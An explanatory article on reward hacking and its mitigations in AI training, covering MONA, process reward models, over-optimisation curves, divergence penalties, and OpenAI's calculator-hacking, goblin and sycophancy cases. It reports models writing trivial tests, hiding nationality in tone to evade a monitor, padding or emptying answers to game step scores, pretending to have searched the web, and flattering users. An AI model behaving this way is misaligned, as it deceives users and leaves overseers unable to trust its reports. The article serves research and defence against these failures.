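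COACH, an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, treats feedback as a measure of an action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. The algorithm does not make an action more likely just because it leads to praise for other actions later.

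Exact advantages would not create positive circuits in the dog's task. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ = 1, and a dog at the corner enters the house half the time and the garden half the time. It needs an average of 4 steps to finish from the corner, 5 from the start and 6 from the garden. Entering the house takes 1 step instead of the average 4, so its advantage is +3. Entering the garden takes 1 + 6 = 7 steps, so its advantage is −3. The other two moves have an advantage of 0 because the dog has no alternative. A full lap therefore totals −3, the same as the reward for its three steps, because the expected future rewards cancel in the same way as potentials.

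Once the dog always enters the house, the advantage of doing so falls to zero. This could explain why real trainers praise less as a dog improves. But their praise didn't fall to zero, so it only loosely resembles an advantage.

Under this reading, feedback goes out of date. A +3 that was correct when the dog often wandered into the garden is wrong once the dog has learned not to, so an algorithm cannot safely reuse old feedback as a fixed reward. The trainer also has to keep track of the agent's current behaviour. Neither COACH nor TAMER has an easy way to handle the 16 trainers who rewarded steps in both directions along the path, because those trainers' feedback on a single step barely distinguishes the right direction from the wrong one.

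Another option is to model the trainer explicitly. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) interpret feedback in light of both the target behaviour and the trainer's teaching strategy, so even silence can be informative. The successful learners in the dog experiments worked similarly, starting from a list of possible target policies and updating the probability of each after every response. One version considered 2,592 policies for a grid of only nine tiles, so larger tasks would need a more compact representation.

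### MONA: approval without later rewards

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply short-sighted learning to a different problem. They want to stop an agent from learning a plan in which an early action sets up a later reward hack, even if the overseer (the person or system that judges the agent) cannot detect the hack.

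Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the later rewards it makes possible. MONA instead trains each action on its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps the overseer judges useful in advance. If a step leads to later reward for reasons the overseer did not foresee, that reward does not reinforce the step.

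The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another language model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA earned less measured reward but produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. These results are averages over ten training runs per method. The researchers had prompted the model to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

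In the second task, the model had to rewrite fictional loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide each one from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality.

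That impossible score was a rough plausibility check. The researchers then tested the models directly by changing the nationality in each application and leaving everything else the same. The ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

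An accident suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid the information in its tone, probably because it tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent did not learn this hack. Its approval scores came from a policy that did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to these scores, agents had to plan further ahead to perform well, but at some planning distances they still performed well without the hack.

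### The cost of MONA

MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, and some of the lost reward may come from good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts at the time and proved to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The language-model experiments provide little evidence about how much reward is lost this way, because the reward that MONA gave up there came mostly from hacks. If the approval scores correctly reflect how well an expert would do from each resulting state, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, but it may not discover strategies the expert could not foresee.

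MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also flatter or mislead the overseer to gain approval for its current action. The researchers recommend more monitoring, rather than MONA, for present systems. They propose MONA mainly for future systems whose strategies people cannot reliably evaluate.

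Approval also has to come from a judgement of the action made without seeing its results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with the outcome of a trial decision by a frozen copy of the model. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to make better-scoring decisions. The requirement rules out several popular ways of automatically scoring the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning, because they rate a step by how well attempts that continue from it turn out.

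## Learned step scores in the training of reasoning models

The automatic step scores that MONA rules out come from process reward models, which are networks that score each step of a solution. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole response. Developers use process reward models mainly for mathematics, where a solution can have many steps. A program can compare the final answer with the correct one, but this does not show which step went wrong. The step scores are a shaping signal meant to give feedback on the steps along the way.

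To train such a network, developers need a label for every step. Human annotators labelled the steps in PRM800K, a large dataset, but human labelling is expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a cheaper method. They had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that labels based on sampled completions are often worse than human ones. The method also fails to catch padding, because a needless step usually leaves the right answer as easy to reach as before and so is labelled correct.

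### How summed scores pay for length

Gao, Xu and colleagues trained small language models on a weighted sum of two rewards. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step added a score of up to 1 point.

The first test used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 24.9 percent of the test problems. Training on the final answer alone raised this to 30.6 percent. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after the first pass through the training questions and got worse in later passes.

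The model had learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, and eventually single words and an emoji. The last few steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 but still increased the total. The whole response had a return of 146.42, which a correct answer in a few steps could not match.

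Adding up step scores can reward padding more than a correct answer. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. It earns 3.5 points for its steps and 5 for its answer, or 8.5 in total. Another response gets the same scores for its first four steps, adds ten needless ones at 0.95 each and never answers the question. It earns 3.5 + 9.5 = 13 points.

A length penalty does not always stop padding from raising a solution's score. Gao, Xu and colleagues added repeated or meaningless steps to correct solutions and compared the returns. Even with a penalty for each step, the padded versions could score higher than the originals. Dividing the total by the number of steps also failed to prevent this in one case, where the padding repeated the final sentence many times.

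They proposed two other corrections. Clip chooses a threshold η and replaces each step score r with

min(r − η, 0).

A step that scores above the threshold now adds nothing to the total, and a step that scores below it subtracts points, so padding can no longer raise the total but errors still lower it.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero, since the check of the final answer already covers it. For a solution of K steps, the total is

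(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r₍K−2₎ − r₍K−1₎) + r₍K−1₎ = r₁.

Only the first step's score survives, however many steps follow. With η = 0.9, the two invented responses earn these totals:

| Response | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4 steps | 8.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| No answer, 14 steps | 13.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Delta lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, even though its intermediate scores also cancel, because the term that remains depends on what the model writes, not just on the question. Training credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, and under Delta these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for the answer. The step scores therefore behave as if their discount factor were zero, as in TAMER, while the reward for the answer counts in full for every step.

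This leaves a small incentive to postpone the answer, because a needless step gets credit for its own score and the final step does not. Applying Clip first removes this incentive for any needless step that scores above the threshold.

In the experiment, accuracy was 30.3 percent with Clip, 30.7 percent with Delta and 31.4 percent with both. All three versions avoided the collapse, but none improved much on the 30.6 percent from checking answers alone. Across six models of up to 7 billion parameters, the combination beat answer checking on MATH in five cases, by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, and scored 0.4 points lower in the sixth. The gains were somewhat larger, at 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

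An outcome reward model added even less. It left accuracy almost unchanged, presumably because it only estimates what the program already checks.

### Counting only the worst step

Developers also use process reward models to choose among finished solutions. They commonly judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one error can invalidate an otherwise good argument. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that training should follow the same rule.

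In Cheng and colleagues' method, the worst step's score becomes the return for that step and for every step before it, because the earlier steps led to the error. Later steps receive zero. Adding a needless step cannot raise the minimum score, so both responses in the invented example have a step-score return of 0.8. In practice, the method approximates the minimum with a weighted sum that gives low scores far more weight.

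The experiment compared summing the step scores with taking their minimum. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 percent on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25, and the average had dropped to about 30 percent by update 80. The model had learned to write the preliminary thinking, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it might make mistakes. Training with the minimum was stable for more than 200 updates.

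Around update 270, however, the model began to game the scores in another way, answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step based only on the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores. A response with no real steps also has no bad step to lower the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. They noticed it because they were logging the accuracy of the final answers without training on it, and accuracy fell sharply while the step-score reward rose.

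Checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this failure. The average rose to 53.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for a model trained on checked answers to all the problems. Most of the 5-point lead (4.5 points) comes from a single benchmark, AMC23. The combination also led on the other two models tested, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. All these figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they do not reflect any later collapse.

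Even with some answers checked, training collapsed at update 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the step scores for a related model. The model had started to produce long, repetitive responses that still contained the correct answer, so the program rewarded them. The researchers tried withholding the reward from responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The collapse came only five updates after the first unusual measurements, which would leave a person monitoring the run little time to stop it.

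### Checked answers, rubrics and generative reward models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, largely avoided this problem when it trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models without success, and it was concerned that rewards from neural networks lead to reward hacking during training. DeepSeek-R1 instead popularised training on rewards that a program can verify.

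Answer checking still rewards right answers reached for the wrong reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why models learn to exploit this. If only the final answer counts, guessing an answer and then verifying it is always better than giving up, and it receives the same reward as a proper derivation. The researchers suggest penalising the process as well as the outcome, but their explanation is a conjecture that they have not tested in training.

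Answer checks can also stop being informative. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), outcome-only rewards reached their ceiling within a few training steps and gave the model little more to learn from. The researchers turned decision rules into programs, which let them check exactly whether each reason a model cited was relevant to its decision. A model that had learned to pad its reasons kept doing so on tasks outside the original synthetic set, but its overall F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, did not reflect the padding.

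Some developers combine the two kinds of reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method that makes the reward for reasoning depend on how the code executes. If failing code received no reward for its reasoning, the long response in the invented example would lose its 13 points. But summed step scores would still favour longer solutions among those that pass.

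Large training projects have returned to learned judgements for work that a program cannot check. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. A rubric is a list of grading criteria, and a generative reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation instead of only outputting a number. The GLM-5 report sets criteria for chat and role-playing data, such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues.

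The survey notes that these practices are often only partly documented, so it is hard to tell how much the scores influence training or how often models game them. Cheng and colleagues suggested that generative reward models might recognise empty replies and endless repetition, but they did not test one.

### Over-optimisation curves

Developers who train on any learned score have to decide when to stop. The best-known measurements of this problem predate the step-score experiments and concern scores for whole responses. They depend on the KL divergence, which measures how far a trained policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀. For a given prompt, it is

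D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the trained policy always gives a response that the starting policy gave one time in eight, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1.

Human judgements are expensive to collect in the numbers needed, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. Its score served as the true reward. It also labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

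R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the size of the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward rises to a peak of 1.36 at d = 2.72. It falls to 0.98 at d = 5, and the gain is gone at d = 7.39, beyond which the policy is worse than before training.

The researchers fitted the formula to data rather than deriving it, and they say it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies gave a higher peak, while α stayed nearly constant. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy five times larger gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

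Random error in the proxy cannot fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. The true reward would then rise, on average, by half as much as the proxy score. Since the measured true reward eventually fell, the proxy's errors must have had some other structure that the policy could exploit.

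*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves in algorithms that train a policy directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. It reports that the same formula fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than it is for the exact formula. Correcting for response length did not prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

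Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If the quality of responses is normally distributed, the best of 2M responses exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of log 2M. A policy has no information about responses outside the data, so in this model it cannot do better than that.

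The practical advice is to raise the divergence limit in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. When M is the limiting factor, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the predicted gain by only about 40 percent. In experiments over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were noise-free, though a curve in plain log M fitted almost as well.

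The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train new policies. They leave tests with human preferences and policy training for future work.

### Limits on optimisation

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward by a multiple of the policy's divergence from the initial policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it worked much like stopping training early: it limited how far the policy moved, but at any given divergence the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a safe limit for one method may not suit the other.

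Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty that compares policies by their occupancy measures, or discounted visit counts. The standard KL penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, so the two policies visit different states.

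They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence. If μ and μ₀ are the visit frequencies of the trained and reference policies, it is

χ² = Σ μ(s, a) [μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1].

KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability of taking an action and the reference policy's, whereas chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. If the trained policy takes an action 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, the logarithm is 6.9 and the ratio is 1,000, so chi-squared penalises behaviour that is very unusual for the reference policy much more heavily.

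This choice comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

If r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.8. A proxy gain of 0.95 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain of 0.7 does not guarantee any improvement. The result applies only if the reference policy has some chance of doing everything the trained policy does. Designers also need an estimate of r, which requires some evidence about the true reward.

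The table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Language model | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
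| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes. The chi-squared penalty did better in every environment, most clearly in the diabetes simulator and in tomato watering, a small grid world. Its lead was small for the language model. A chatbot's response to a single prompt counts as one action, so comparing actions is the same as comparing visits, and only the change from KL to chi-squared could matter. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

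These results show each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Developers usually cannot measure the true reward, so they would have to choose the strength some other way. The chi-squared penalty performed well over a wider range of strengths, but it relies on another trained network to estimate how the visit frequencies differ. The researchers also show that no general guarantee of improvement is possible.

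Another approach limits the policy's reward without restricting how far the policy can change. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off. The method subtracts a reference value from the reward model's score and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A centred score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 0.982 and a score of 8 becomes 0.9997. Raising the score from 4 to 8 therefore adds less than 0.02 to the reward, so the policy gains little from pursuing extreme scores.

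The method outperformed the other reward transformations tested on Gemma2-2B, a small language model. Fu and colleagues say that such shaping only partly mitigates reward hacking. A sigmoid preserves the ranking of responses, so a response that the reward model wrongly scores highest still gets the highest reward. Limiting each score also does not limit their sum. In Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiment, step scores could not exceed 1, but the model gamed them by adding steps.

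Developers can also train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest, so that a response has to fool every model to earn a high reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, as *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports. Ensembles help most when their members make different mistakes. Several process reward models that all read from left to right might give "Thank you" the same high score, because none of them had information showing that the response was about to end.

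## Two stray rewards in ChatGPT: web-tool use and a "Nerdy" personality

The step-score experiments used models built for research, but two odd habits in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, reached ChatGPT users. The model sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, and it mentioned goblins unusually often. OpenAI classes the first habit as reward hacking and traced the second to a reward for a playful personality.

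### Calculator hacking

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) defines calculator hacking as using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. In an invented example, a user asks when a museum opens. The model uses its browser to work out 2 + 2, then gives the opening time from memory as if it had looked it up. Even if the answer is right, the model has given the user a false reason to trust it.

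The behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives overall deception rates in ordinary ChatGPT traffic of 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 percent for its successor, GPT-5.2. Those totals also include invented facts and overconfident answers, so they do not show how much of the drop came from less calculator hacking.

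Williams and colleagues call the behaviour a new form of reward hacking but do not say which reward caused it. A reward for using the browser, given without checking what the model used it for, could produce it, which would make the case closely resemble the soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball. A penalty for poor citations might also produce it, because a calculation involves no web page to cite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which fits the second explanation but is weak evidence for it.

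If the reward was for browser use, a simple plausibility check would compare it with a log of what the model typed into the browser, and flag rewards given for arithmetic instead of a search. The model might then learn to run a search just to pass the check and ignore the results. A stronger check would test whether the answer depended on the pages the model opened.

### Replaying conversations before release

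OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. Developers usually test a new model on prompts that they wrote or selected to provoke particular failures, and such prompts may not reveal a failure that nobody has thought of. Deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations instead. It has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
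2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind they want to track. A language model applies these prompts to the responses, and the share it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

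The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. When grading for misalignment, the language model also read the tested model's reasoning, which can include an acknowledgement that it had not searched. The method would work less well on a model whose reasoning hid its intentions.

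Real conversations also make the test harder to recognise, so a model is less likely to behave well only because it has detected a test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out evaluations from a mixture of transcripts. It flagged 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 after they already knew about calculator hacking, and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it rests on one relatively common behaviour.

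### A forecast that was 21 times too low

In a harder test, the researchers predicted how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They registered their first forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and froze new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before they looked at the outcomes.

The table shows four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

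| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. For calculator hacking, it predicted that the rate would fall to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but the rate tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about 3.

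To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to the openings of its own real conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the rates they had observed in ChatGPT, but this one did not. In the worst forecasts, this mismatch contributed more to the error than any change in what users were asking. Without it, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they ran the simulated model through different software from the live product, which they say they have since corrected.

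Conversations that use tools remain harder to replay, because a web search or a file may give a different result the second time. In a later test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a second language model simulated the tools. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent that guessing would produce. This result is encouraging for coding agents, but it does not show that the simulation reproduces browser use in ChatGPT.

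Most forecasts were much closer than the one for calculator hacking. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models studied. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average, under the scoring rule chosen in advance, than assuming every rate would stay the same. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed, coming closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

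The miss also weakens the case for the audit. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 100,000 responses would have contained about two examples, which an audit could easily overlook. Real users were encountering it 35 times in every 100,000 responses. Even an accurate simulation cannot reliably detect very rare failures, and OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

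Underestimates are especially harmful when developers use the forecasts to decide what to investigate. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI piloted the method and checked for calculator hacking, among other behaviours. It concluded that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely, and said it would have investigated further if the results had been substantially worse. Calculator hacking still affected only 0.035 percent of responses after it tripled, so the conclusion may be fair for the more serious categories. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

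### Tracing the goblins

Deployment simulation can alert developers to a bad habit without showing which reward caused it. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI searched for and found the reward behind the goblins.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

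The audit that Williams and colleagues describe would probably have missed ChatGPT's increasing mentions of goblins, because a metaphor about a goblin is not misaligned in their sense. They report calculator hacking as the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT during a period when goblin mentions were also rising. Counting words in the simulated responses and comparing the counts with the previous model's might have caught the increase.

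Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they came from. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. An internet trend would probably have spread the word more evenly across personalities.

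The concentration did not prove that a reward was responsible, because the hidden instructions for the Nerdy personality might have been enough to produce a few mentions of goblins. They told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. But the instructions could not easily explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

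### Comparing rollouts of the same task

Developers usually collect several rollouts of each task and may score them with more than one reward. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts of the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it consistently gave higher scores to the rollouts with those words.

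In an invented example, the model answers one physics question eight times. The three answers that mention a goblin have an average personality score of 0.74 and the other five average 0.68, so the goblin answers have an advantage of 0.06 on that question. Averaging such differences over many tasks gives a figure for a whole dataset. Answers have to be compared within the same task because some tasks might both prompt more mentions of goblins and earn higher personality scores, as questions about fantasy games might. If OpenAI had pooled all its rollouts, goblin answers could then have scored higher on average even if the reward did not favor goblins.

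The creature words had a positive advantage in 76.2 percent of the datasets, which shows how consistent the preference was. OpenAI does not say how large the advantage was, but even a small one can matter over many training updates.

OpenAI also does not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that could produce 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more would be positive only about 1.3 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it becomes more plausible if OpenAI compared many different rewards.

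It is harder to rule out that answers with goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, and that the reward may have favoured the liveliness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in finished answers and scoring them again, much as the MONA researchers changed only the nationality in each loan application. The published account describes no such test. The distinction matters little for finding the source of the habit, since this reward would have made goblins more common in both cases. It matters more for repairing the reward, because a rule against creature words would not remove a broader bias towards a certain style of joke.

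### How the habit outlived its reward

The personality reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other responses. To see whether the mentions were spreading, OpenAI tracked their rate during training with and without those instructions. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions had tripled from 3 to 9 percent of Nerdy answers, they would also have roughly tripled in other answers, perhaps from 0.04 to 0.12 percent.

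OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in another. The parallel rise supports this conclusion, but the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also trained a model without the personality reward and found no increase.

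Fine-tuning data gave the habit a second way to spread. In supervised fine-tuning, developers often collect a model's own answers and train it, or its successor, to imitate them. Once the personality reward had made goblins more common in rollouts, some of the rollouts selected for imitation mentioned them, and a model trained on those would mention goblins even more. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also mentioned too often, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

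OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 was never offered with the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality.

Removing a reward, like stopping training, does not undo earlier updates to the policy. It also does not delete the examples that an earlier model contributed to the training data. The delay in finding the cause therefore mattered, because OpenAI noticed the rise in November but did not explain it until after GPT-5.4 launched in March. The paired comparison needed only saved rollouts and their scores, so OpenAI could perhaps have run it months earlier if it had thought a harmless-looking tic was worth investigating.

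When employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the text that Codex gives the model before each session. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported the instruction from files that OpenAI had published for Codex. The instruction, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

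Such an instruction is quick to add, but it does not change the policy. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. Developers also cannot write an instruction against a habit they have not noticed.

### Reward hacking or a side effect

OpenAI's account of the goblins does not use the term "reward hacking", and whether the term fits depends partly on which answers one considers. In Nerdy answers, the model raised a proxy reward by mentioning goblins. But the intended objective was playful language, and a goblin metaphor is playful. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The metaphors worked against the objective only when they became repetitive or displaced better ones, so the Nerdy answers are a mild case of over-optimisation.

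The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so goblin mentions elsewhere did not earn it and are better described as a side effect of training on a biased reward. They would count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only if the trained model served the intended objective worse than a reference model did, and OpenAI published no measurement of whether they made answers less useful.

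Calculator hacking fits the term better, because the model misrepresented what it had done and users could rely on a search that never took place. The two cases differ in harm but not in how rewards work. Training would have reinforced any trait that the personality reward happened to favour, and that trait could have spread to other answers in the same way. Flattery, which became a problem in ChatGPT after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, would have done more damage than goblins and been harder to find by counting words.

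## The thumbs-up signal in the April 2025 GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when it should have corrected or cautioned them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In a milder example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

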